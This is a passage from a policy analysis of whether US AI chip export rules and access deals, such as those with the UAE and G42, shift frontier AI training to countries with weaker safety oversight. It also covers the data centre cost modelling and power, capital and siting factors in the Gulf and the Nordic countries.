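Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) develop this argument further in *The Compute Coalition*, where they expect countries that host training to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must carry out. They also argue that authoritarian governments make catastrophic accidents more likely, because officials who suppress dissent and punish bad news do not hear about failures in time, as at Chernobyl. Two of the three wrote the Foreign Policy article a year earlier, basing their case almost entirely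 on security and dependence.

### Objections to each premise

Critics of the first premise can cite work by its supporters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres and found that the time it takes to get electricity affects returns more than any other supply-side factor they considered. Critics can argue from this that chip rules might make little difference to where companies build. But a site with plenty of power still needs chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote of the Gulf states, which already had money and energy in 2025, that "all they need are the chips."

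The Diffusion Rule seems to have rested on the same premise. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim of the rule was to concentrate large frontier training in the United States and trusted partners.

Another objection is that host countries would buy their chips from China instead. The Middle East Institute warns that if the United States turned away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, it would create a vacuum for China to fill. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's AI chip production in 2026 at only 1% to 2% of the American total, which leaves China little to export.

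The senators also had a point about scarcity. Nvidia's newest chips were sold out until the end of 2025, so any sent to the Gulf were unavailable to American buyers. According to CEPA, a think tank, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, replied that the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large as its own. Such funding could bring jobs and buildings to the United States, but it would not relieve a shortage of chips.

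To establish the premise, researchers would need cases where developers changed their plans after a country gained or lost access to chips, with its power, land and capital staying roughly the same. Announcements are poor evidence because a company may announce a site it would have built anyway or one it never builds.

The second premise is that chips sent to these countries will be used for frontier training. Hosts may want chips mainly to run finished models, and Goodrich expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Middle East. Supporters point to the scale of the plans. In 2025, Just Security cited an unnamed US official who thought the world's most powerful training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE. A large cluster that first runs finished models could also be used for training later. But the premise needs evidence of actual training, including a named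 model, where its final run happened and roughly how much of the computation took place there.

The third premise looks weakest for American developers, because they escape few federal duties by training abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would answer that secrecy also matters, because a government that hides failures supervises poorly whatever its laws require. That is a reason to expect weaker oversight in autocracies, but it doesn't show how weak oversight is in any particular one.

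Their description of Gulf regulation as "swift or nonexistent" comes from a passage about building data centres quickly. How fast a government approves a data centre doesn't show whether it inspects the models that developers train there.

Written rules also have little effect if nobody can enforce them. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* judges that many Southeast Asian governments lack the expertise, more than the will, to trace who owns a company and what it does with its chips. Checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes different skills, which may be even harder to find. Testing the premise therefore requires comparing the host country with the place the training left, on both their legal duties and the staff and powers to enforce them.

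The most direct objection to the fourth premise is that American law still applies to American companies when they operate abroad. Sacks stressed that US cloud companies would own and run "the vast majority" of the computing power in the UAE deal. Richardson and colleagues think that jurisdiction over US operators may be the government's strongest means of influencing AI abroad after chip controls.

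They also see its limits, since the US government would probably have to negotiate such claims with host governments and has few alternatives to export controls where the operator is not American. Just Security raised the possibility in 2025 that a Gulf government might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to it. The premise needs evidence about whether a regulator conducting an actual investigation would require access to the developer's documents and staff or to the machines themselves.

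Some writers on safety want to use the supply of chips to get countries to adopt good rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Under the domestic rules Belfield has in mind, developers would notify the government before a frontier training run and share safety test results. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggested to Transformer that conditional chip sales could grow into a similar multilateral system.

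Anyone who wants the US to make chip access conditional on safety rules has reason to regret a deal without them, since the US has less to bargain with once it has granted access. But no US administration has yet set such a condition, so the deal gives up only bargaining power that the US might have used for safety later.

### How changing rules could weaken conditions

Another argument is that frequent changes in US policy give host countries reason to seek a named exemption or a bilateral promise that will outlast the next change. These countries plan power stations and data centres for decades, while American rules can change within months. If the US government grants such an exemption or promise, the conditions attached to ordinary licences no longer apply, and neighbouring countries ask for the same.

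Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give an example of why governments want guarantees. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The paper recommends that such countries negotiate guaranteed access. The order concerned finished models, not chips, but it would give governments reason to distrust American promises about both.

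The UAE fits the pattern best. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the chip exports it approved in November 2025. Eight months later it exempted G42 from the licences that carried such requirements. The Just Security article predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would seek similar terms. In May 2025 Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, had told Axios that the Gulf deals suggested a shift from multilateral coordination to "transactional" bilateral ones.

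Just Security also noted in 2025 that the US government had leverage over the Gulf only because it already restricted chip sales there. Officials who wanted similar bargains elsewhere might therefore impose new licence requirements first. BIS imposed such requirements on five more countries in November 2026, but it cited the risk of diversion, and no evidence so far shows that it wants to use them as leverage.

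Unpredictable rules could just as easily keep training in the United States. A developer planning a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars has good reason to avoid a country that may lose its chip supply. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for most states and advise them to secure control over inference instead. Many governments may therefore react to volatility by building data centres that never train a frontier model. Supporters of the case against export policy can answer that volatility makes an exemption more valuable, because the few hosts that have one become much safer places to build than the rest.

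Exemptions can also expire or be narrowed. G42's expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and the November rule put a new limit on exempt companies' services to Chinese customers. G42's exemption freed it from security conditions, which makes theft or diversion easier but does not remove any duty to test models. Supporting the argument would require a record of the terms before and after each exemption, and evidence that host governments sought exemptions because the rules kept changing.

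### Hosts that promise light regulation

Countries that want data centres may also compete by regulating less. Governments can encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move an activity to wherever the rules suit them best. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes how countries and companies use regulation strategically in international competition. If one host attracts developers by promising not to regulate them, others may feel they have to do the same. This would be a race to the bottom in safety rules, unlike the race for cheap energy that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described.

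Argentina has made such a promise openly. On 4 June 2026 President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times of a "commitment to keep AI unregulated so that it can develop freely" (Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026)). They also proposed a legal form for companies run entirely by AI agents. In June 2024 Demian Reidel, then Milei's chief economic adviser, had already pitched the country as a "hedge" for companies facing tighter rules on both sides of the Atlantic, according to PYMNTS. By November 2026 Milei was presenting Argentina as a haven from the growing backlash against data centres elsewhere (ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026)).

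The Gulf offers are less clear. In 2024 an investor suggested a Gulf economic zone without copyright, where developers could train models without fear of lawsuits, but Semafor's *A radical idea to make the UAE an AI innovation hub* found no sign that Emirati leaders would consider it. Saudi Arabia drafted a law to attract foreign data centres, and a lawyer in Riyadh told Computer Weekly that it would give the kingdom an advantage over countries that hesitate to "cede sovereignty over foreign facilities". Ceding sovereignty need not weaken oversight, because if another country's law applied inside the data centre, that country's safety rules might apply too.

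A promise of light regulation may also fail to attract anyone. Agustino Fontevecchia, in Buenos Aires Times' *A robot oasis and billionaire’s playground in Argentina* (2026), called the Argentine plan "a tad bit naïve" because American and Chinese companies control the talent, technology and infrastructure. He also referred to a "supposed" $25 billion deal with OpenAI for a data centre in Patagonia. Supporters of the argument can reply that a host needs to attract only one large developer, but they would have to show that the developer came for the lack of rules and not for cheap land or power.

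Even then, export policy might not have been the cause. BIS does not enforce a licence requirement on AI chips for Argentina, so a developer could have moved there to avoid regulation under any of the recent American rules. Under the November rule, however, a Brazilian or French operator now needs a licence to bring advanced chips into Brazil but not into neighbouring Argentina. If such an operator moved a planned training cluster from Brazil to Argentina because of the licence requirement, American policy would have sent it to a country whose government has promised not to regulate AI.

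## The case that it does not, and the case for access deals

People reject this argument for two different reasons. Some think export policy has little effect on where developers do their largest training runs, because electricity, money and construction speed matter more. Others accept that access deals can bring training to a country such as the UAE, but think this improves oversight, because a host that depends on American chips has to accept American conditions. The first position weakens the second, because if access to chips hardly affects where developers train, the US government has less to bargain with when it offers that access.

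### Power, money and building speed

Besides chips, a frontier cluster needs a city's worth of electricity, tens of billions of dollars, permits, builders who can finish before the chips are out of date, and technicians on site to replace failed parts. In most rich countries, access to chips was not the obstacle. Companies in Britain, Japan and Canada could import Nvidia's chips without a US licence under every rule that BIS has enforced since 2022. Yet the two largest known AI data centres are in Indiana and Tennessee, so something other than chip policy kept the biggest sites out of those three countries.

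The timing of the first Gulf projects also supports this view. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but American companies repeatedly announced projects there over the following year. Transformer attributed their interest to power shortages and slow permitting at home, and to Gulf governments' ability to build power stations quickly and their money to invest. Looser export rules cannot have caused that interest, although companies may have expected the rules to loosen.

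According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE has reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. A developer short of capital could therefore use Emirati funds to build in Texas instead of the UAE.

Some critics of the administration accept part of this argument. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the government's export promotion scheme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. If the scheme approved only such deals, it would not displace anything.

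Sam Altman's dealings with the UAE are harder to explain on this view. In late 2024 Transformer wrote that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly discussed building data centres with the UAE and turned to American sites only when officials in Washington expressed concern. A new administration then supported such projects, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. The UAE's land, energy and wealth can hardly have changed in those months. This suggests that the US government's attitude can determine whether a leading developer builds in the Gulf, although the evidence concerns a planned site rather than a training run.

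The location of today's largest sites is also weaker evidence about the Gulf than about Japan. Gulf buyers needed licences for most of the time companies were planning those sites, so nobody knows how much the companies would have built in Abu Dhabi without that requirement. Proximity to a developer's staff probably matters least. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses a campus in Indiana.

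The view therefore explains well why countries with unrestricted access to chips did not attract the largest sites. It explains the Gulf case less well, and it does not cover Chinese developers, whose access to chips US law restricts directly.

### Chips in exchange for conditions

In December 2024 an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, which drew on dozens of interviews, sorted opinion on AI exports into three strategies:

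- Control would keep advanced chips within a small group of close allies.
- Diffusion would sell them widely, so that other countries come to rely on American technology and standards.
- Leverage would sell them in return for specific concessions.

The case for access deals combines diffusion and leverage. Some supporters of leverage wanted host countries to make concessions about AI itself. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed using chip licences to spread safety and security rules. The terms might require a host country to report AI incidents, protect model weights, set up a national AI safety institute and make data centres check who their customers are. A host that accepted all of these terms would have the beginnings of real safety oversight.

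An access deal would secure promises that a refusal would not, and the host country would remain dependent on the US after the first sale. Chips age within a few years, so the host would need further shipments, and American companies might be running the machines. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a preliminary agreement to send the UAE up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, about 400,000 of which would go to American firms operating there. If the UAE broke its promises, the US government could stop the next shipment or give orders to those firms.

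American officials make a version of this argument but say little about safety. In the Federal Register, BIS justified upgrading the UAE's export status by citing military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own controls on sensitive goods. It also said it keeps an export control officer in the country to help catch illegal resale. Chips were one part of a wider military and commercial bargain. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that the rule also lets Americans finance or service certain missile and drone work there without a licence.

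The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, has a broader aim. CyberScoop quotes the order as seeking worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) says that selected proposals can receive loans, guarantees and technical help, and that packages must comply with export controls.

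The Department of Commerce (2026) opened the first call for proposals in April. By November it had chosen 33 groups and renamed the programme American SI Exports, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for advanced AI.

### What the conditions cover

The term "governance models" could cover a duty to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but the selection criteria include no such duty. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), officials consider export-control risks, end users, cybersecurity and whether a package serves the national interest. Companies from countries of concern cannot take part. The criteria apply to the sellers, so a host government can buy without passing a law or creating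 a regulator.

One criterion could help oversight indirectly. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns a model in the package, so the US government could usually regulate the model's developer if it later chose to.

Earlier schemes mentioned safety but did not require tests. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a host country had to assure the US government that technology sent to an approved data centre would be "safe and secure". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the Diffusion Rule as rewarding those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". In practice, both schemes aimed to keep the technology from unauthorised users. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, mentions only "security requirements and standards" for export deals.

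In October 2025, Chavez compared four large Gulf projects and found a binding agreement of this kind in only one, the partnership between Microsoft and G42. The two companies promised to obey US export law, raise their security standards and prevent diversion. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. Neither company has published the text, and none of the terms Chavez describes requires anyone to evaluate a model's safety. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres, so it might not apply if G42 trained a model on machines it ran itself.

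Sources disagree about what this bargain achieved. The Council on Foreign Relations called the removal of Huawei equipment a condition of Microsoft's investment, while Chavez describes it as G42's own decision, made under geopolitical pressure. In either case, the prospect of American chips and money seems to have changed G42's behavior, which is good evidence that dependence can produce security concessions.

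Chavez expected export licences for the other projects to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require usage logs, audits and American inspections. A safety regulator would want some of the same tools. Logs showing that one customer used 50,000 chips for three months could reveal an undeclared frontier training run, but not whether the resulting model could help someone design a weapon.

Officials would also have to look at the logs. Chavez notes that no US body is responsible for monitoring how American AI technology is used abroad, and that even the scheme for approved data centres would not necessarily show how operators train models. The brief proposes agreements between governments, standard rules for data centres and enforceable company contracts, with more staff to check compliance. It aims to protect American technology and strategic interests, and it does not propose mandatory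 tests for dangerous capabilities either.

The Carnegie analysis also described a safety argument for refusing chips. Each additional country with enough computing power to train frontier models could add a competitor, and developers in a closer race have less time for testing. This argument applies more to chips for G42 or Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, than to an American developer's site in the Gulf, which adds no new competitor.

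### Conditions after the licence

The US government writes many of its conditions into export licences. Since July 2026 it has not required licences for chips going to G42 or the other exempt organisations in the UAE, so any conditions on those chips have to be set another way.

The general rules on dangerous uses and the November limit on Chinese customers still apply. Microsoft's contract with G42 should also outlast the licences, but Microsoft itself would have to enforce it against a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

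Regular reviews are harder to replace. Chavez worried that even under licensing, an operator with 100,000 chips might add a few thousand at a time, along with more power and another building, until the site was far larger than anything American officials had assessed. An exempt operator does not have to apply for permission at any stage. The US government could still cut off supplies after a breach, but the harm would already have been done, and punishing a military partner would also hurt the United States.

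Defenders can answer that G42's exemption is conditional. If G42 became American-owned or incorporated in the US to keep the exemption after April 2027, the US government would have a much stronger claim to regulate it as a developer, which could be more valuable than an inspection clause.

Supporters of access deals can also argue that the deals should be compared with refusing access, which would leave the US government with no contract, no logs and no American operators on site. They can add that the government could hardly insist that developers in Abu Dhabi run tests that federal law does not require in Texas. On this account, the deals lack safety terms because the US government did not ask for them, and it could still ask in a later negotiation.

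Recent events in Malaysia suggest that a host country that depends on American chips may change its laws to keep them. On 12 November 2026, with tighter US rules in prospect, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, presents this as a response to American pressure. However, the proposal concerns chips rather than the behaviour of models, and the pressure came from a threatened restriction, not an access deal. No one has yet tested whether the same pressure could produce a law on model safety.

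### Whether a refused host could turn to China

The case for access deals is strongest if a country that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. In December 2024 the Carnegie analysis judged that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many, but warned that this could change. By October 2025 Chavez thought the US government was running out of time, because Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were building AI infrastructure abroad. The brief identifies no foreign cluster of Chinese chips large enough for frontier training.

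The low estimate of Chinese chip production by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggests that China still has few chips to spare in 2026. Chinese developers' use of American chips also suggests a shortage. Johnson reports that the November rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Chinese developers would have less reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if equally good Chinese ones were plentiful at home. A foreign government seeking Chinese chips would have to compete with these developers for the same limited supply.

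This evidence is indirect. Chinese developers may prefer Nvidia's software or want more capacity than any one supplier can offer, and the Chinese government could supply one important partner despite shortages at home. China is also a more realistic supplier for inference than for training, because inference can often use less advanced chips. According to the Carnegie analysis, Saudi Arabia expanded joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, while it faced American restrictions.

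A country that is refused US chips can therefore still find Chinese partners, models and perhaps enough chips to run those models, and the US government would lose influence over that work. But in late 2026 the country would struggle to get enough Chinese chips to train a frontier model, so refusal is more likely to leave it without a frontier training run than with one beyond American influence.

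### Where the three views part

The argument that export policy displaces training and the two views that oppose it disagree on five points.

| Disputed point | Export policy displaces training | Power and money decide | Access deals improve oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What drives the choice of site? | Access to chips, where power and money are already available | Power, capital and building speed; chips matter at the margin | Chips matter enough that hosts will accept conditions to get them |
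| What have access deals moved? | Computing that companies would otherwise have built in the United States | Mainly projects that companies wanted anyway | Host countries, away from Chinese suppliers |
| What has restriction moved? | Chinese developers' training, to rented chips in third countries | Few of the leading runs | Refused hosts, towards China |
| Is host-country law weaker? | Yes, and so are the institutions that would enforce it | Perhaps, but few leading runs take place there | Perhaps, but conditions on chips can compensate |
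| Does location matter for enforcement? | Yes, because a government has less power on foreign soil | Seldom in practice, while the leading runs stay in the United States | Less than who supplies the chips and who runs the data centre |

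## What decides where a large AI data centre is built

Companies that build large AI data centres care most about how soon they can get electricity to the chips, and less about power prices, taxes and building costs. They are unlikely to choose a country without access to American chips, but so many countries have access that it gives none of them an advantage over the others. The evidence for this comes mainly from one financial model and from satellite surveys of sites, and both have gaps.

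### Where the chips are now

The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's list from late November 2026. IT power in the table means power for the computing hardware alone.

| Site | State | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
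| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The order changes quickly. In Epoch AI's previous ranking New Carlisle was first, and a Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, was fifth with 473 MW.

The full list has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, although Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the list. China is the largest gap. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites on an earlier version were Chinese, because open sources reveal little about construction there. The list is better for finding the biggest American sites than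 for estimating each country's share of capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use older estimates, from 2025, which put the United States' share of AI computing power at almost three-quarters, China's at 14% and the European Union's at less than 5%. They also say that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle alone. Richardson and colleagues cite a lower American share, 54%, but that estimate is for computing capacity in general. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, including chips they keep abroad, up from 63% in early 2024.

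None of these figures separates training from inference, and companies often keep secret who rents how much of a site. The best public clue to whether a site is used for frontier training is its size. A 100 MW site was large enough in mid-2024, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues no longer consider it so. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each own or rent one of the four largest sites, so most frontier training probably takes place in the United States. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* cannot confirm this. Its chart shows American and Chinese models accounting for nearly all estimated training compute, but it classifies models by the developer's country, so a Chinese model trained in Malaysia would appear under China.

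Planned capacity also far exceeds operating capacity. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud company with several projects in Norway, had 461,000 chips running or under contract at the end of August 2026. About 25,000 of them were running. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for very large AI data centres by June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one.

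### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same hypothetical data centre in ten countries to find out what makes a site attractive. It has 100 MW of capacity and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a large technology company owns it and pays for it out of profits. The model adds up twelve years of income, subtracts building costs, running costs and taxes, and adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts later income at about 6% a year, since money received later is worth less. The result for the United States is about $10 billion.

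The authors then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. Delaying all of a project's cash flows by a year at a 6% discount rate reduces their present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, and the model's figure for a one-year delay is about 5.5%. An owner that borrows at a higher rate would lose more. A frontier developer would also lose more, because the model values computing power at its rental price and leaves out what a company loses when a competitor trains a better model first.

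Developers that deliver data centres late can lose customers. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after repeated delays. Anthropic can end part of its contract with Nscale if Nscale misses a deadline.

Chips and other computing equipment make up roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of building a site, and they cost about the same everywhere. Cheap land and labour therefore make little difference to the total, of which land is about 1%. India has much lower building costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

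### The UAE before and during the war

In the model, the UAE ranked first of the ten countries before the war with Iran, with a project there worth about 3.5% more than the same one in the United States. Finland, Canada and India ranked below the United States, and Germany ranked last. Finland, Canada and India would all overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer.

Researchers estimated that a company in the UAE needed about 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A Just Security article that two of them helped write describes this as the time to connect a 100 MW data centre, but it covers construction as well as the grid connection. It leaves out early planning and the further year or so a site needs to reach full capacity. Each figure is the average of two cases, waiting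 for the grid and starting with gas turbines on site, which take 30 and 18 months in the United States.

The Emirati figure is the less reliable of the two. It rests largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction, and estimates outside the United States are rated only low to moderate confidence. Two months also seem too short to explain a 3.5% advantage. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American site about 1.8%, so the UAE's speed might account for a third of the gap. Lower taxes may explain some of the rest.

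The war removes the advantage even on mild assumptions:

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-computing building costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of building cost | UAE value compared with US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place. Even that ranking may be too high, because the scenario may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a report that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. An owner insuring a whole site at that price each year would pay five times what the scenario assumes, although many owners would insure only part of their site.

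Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, and as of July 2026 the company's servers there had been offline since March. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that state-backed Emirati firms kept working on their largest AI campus despite the attacks.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a separate comparison by GovAI, a research organisation in Britain, found no cost advantage for the UAE even without a war. It estimates that a 100 MW site costs about the same in total in the UAE as in the United States, where construction is more expensive but energy is cheaper. The comparison leaves out differences in connection time, which account for much of the UAE's advantage in the Carnegie model. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the Gulf because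 of subsidies, because Emirati investment opens up other business, or because they want an alternative if projects at home are delayed.

Both studies cover sites far smaller than the largest on Epoch's list. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the results hold for a 1 GW site because most costs rise in proportion to size. But finding a spare gigawatt on a power grid is harder than finding ten separate blocks of 100 MW, so speed probably matters more for frontier training than it does in the model.

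### Power, money, neighbours and chips

Waiting times for a grid connection vary widely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, drawing mostly on the International Energy Agency, report waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain, and under three in Malaysia. The US average is one to three years. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first.

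American companies often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. xAI installed about 460 MW of gas turbines for its first Colossus site, and developers of around 30% of planned US data centres expect to use some power made on site. This can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power and pollutes the surrounding area. Turbines are also in short supply, and one of the largest makers has already sold all it can produce through 2028. Without on-site power, American building times would probably be closer to Germany's.

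Speed also varies within the United States. Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within 18 months. Among the first American sites that Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from one to 3.6 years.

The price of power matters less than its availability. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which electricity costs less than 5% of the site's revenue. The Next Web reports prices of about 11 cents for industrial users in the Gulf before the war and 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe. At the top of that range, power would cost more than five times the US price, which would hurt the site's finances more than a year's delay would. High prices can therefore rule out some European countries, but price rarely determines the choice between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

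Capital matters because the sums are large. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The biggest American companies have mostly paid for their sites out of profits, but Epoch AI expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, outside money, including money from Gulf governments, becomes more attractive. Epoch's study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to hold back growth in the near future. Ordinary tax breaks have a modest effect in the cost model. India's twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data centre companies may be an exception, since it would lift India above the United States in the model's most optimistic case.

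Distance to users affects inference more than training, because nobody is waiting for a reply while a model trains. Even for inference, the delay is small. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal from London to northern Norway and back takes about 20 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. Laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country or region are a stronger reason to serve customers from nearby.

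Local opposition mostly works by causing delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe US opposition as a real political movement, driven by worries about energy bills, the environment and jobs, and warn that protests and lawsuits can hold up projects for years.

The cost model assumes that every country can import the same GB200s at the same price, so it leaves out export licences. A late licence would count as one more delay. Because companies usually install the chips last, that delay would be expensive only if the building was ready before the licence arrived. After the deals of May 2025, the Gulf states waited about six months for approval of their first large shipments, which were enough to fill roughly one 100 MW site in each country.

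Refusing an export licence does more damage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that this data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. A site under construction at Narvik in Norway should reach 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW, about six times as much computing capacity per megawatt, because it will have newer Nvidia chips. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the scarcer resource for Chinese developers.

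### The Nordic countries

Access to American chips does not seem to be enough to attract frontier training. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark face few US restrictions on chips, yet they do not have much frontier training. They also have cheap hydropower and wind power, and a climate that reduces the cost of cooling. Their AI law is comparatively strict. Sweden, Finland and Denmark apply the EU's AI Act, and Norway, like Iceland, usually adopts EU market rules through the European Economic Area.

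Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026) counts more than 50 data centres under construction or planned in the region. Far less is running, at least among the sites with known AI tenants.

| Site | Country | Stage | Size | Tenant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Øvrebø | Norway | Operating | 42 MW | CoreWeave, possibly for OpenAI |
| Narvik | Norway | Under construction | 92 MW expected at first | Microsoft |
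| Glomfjord | Norway | Under construction, late | Unclear | ByteDance |
| Hemnes | Norway | Proposed | Up to 1,000 MW | Unclear |
| Borlänge | Sweden | Under construction | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jämsä | Finland | Proposed | €10 billion | Unclear |
| Copenhagen | Denmark | Leased | 22.5 MW | CoreWeave |

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre site in Narvik, in July 2025. Its *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out plans for 230 MW, with another 290 MW to follow, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, but OpenAI never signed the contract. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there, adding to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026)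 reported. OpenAI now plans to get computing power in Norway through Microsoft, which Techzine describes as the cheaper arrangement. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) reported that the Stargate name seemed to be no longer in use.

Construction is also behind the original schedule. Epoch AI found no working buildings in satellite images from July 2026, but expected two to be in full use by the end of the year (*Microsoft Narvik Norway*). Norwegian reporting suggests a later date. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that the contractor has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish in 2027.

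If the Narvik site reaches 265,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months, so it is a plausible place to train a mid-2025 frontier model. But The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* describes Microsoft's first contract as capacity for European customers, which sounds more like inference than training.

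The data centre at Øvrebø, in southern Norway, has been running since about July 2025. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates its capacity at 51,000 H100-equivalents and labels OpenAI's use of it as speculative. Repeating Grok 4's training run there would take about ten months, slightly longer than Epoch's nine-month limit for an economical training run.

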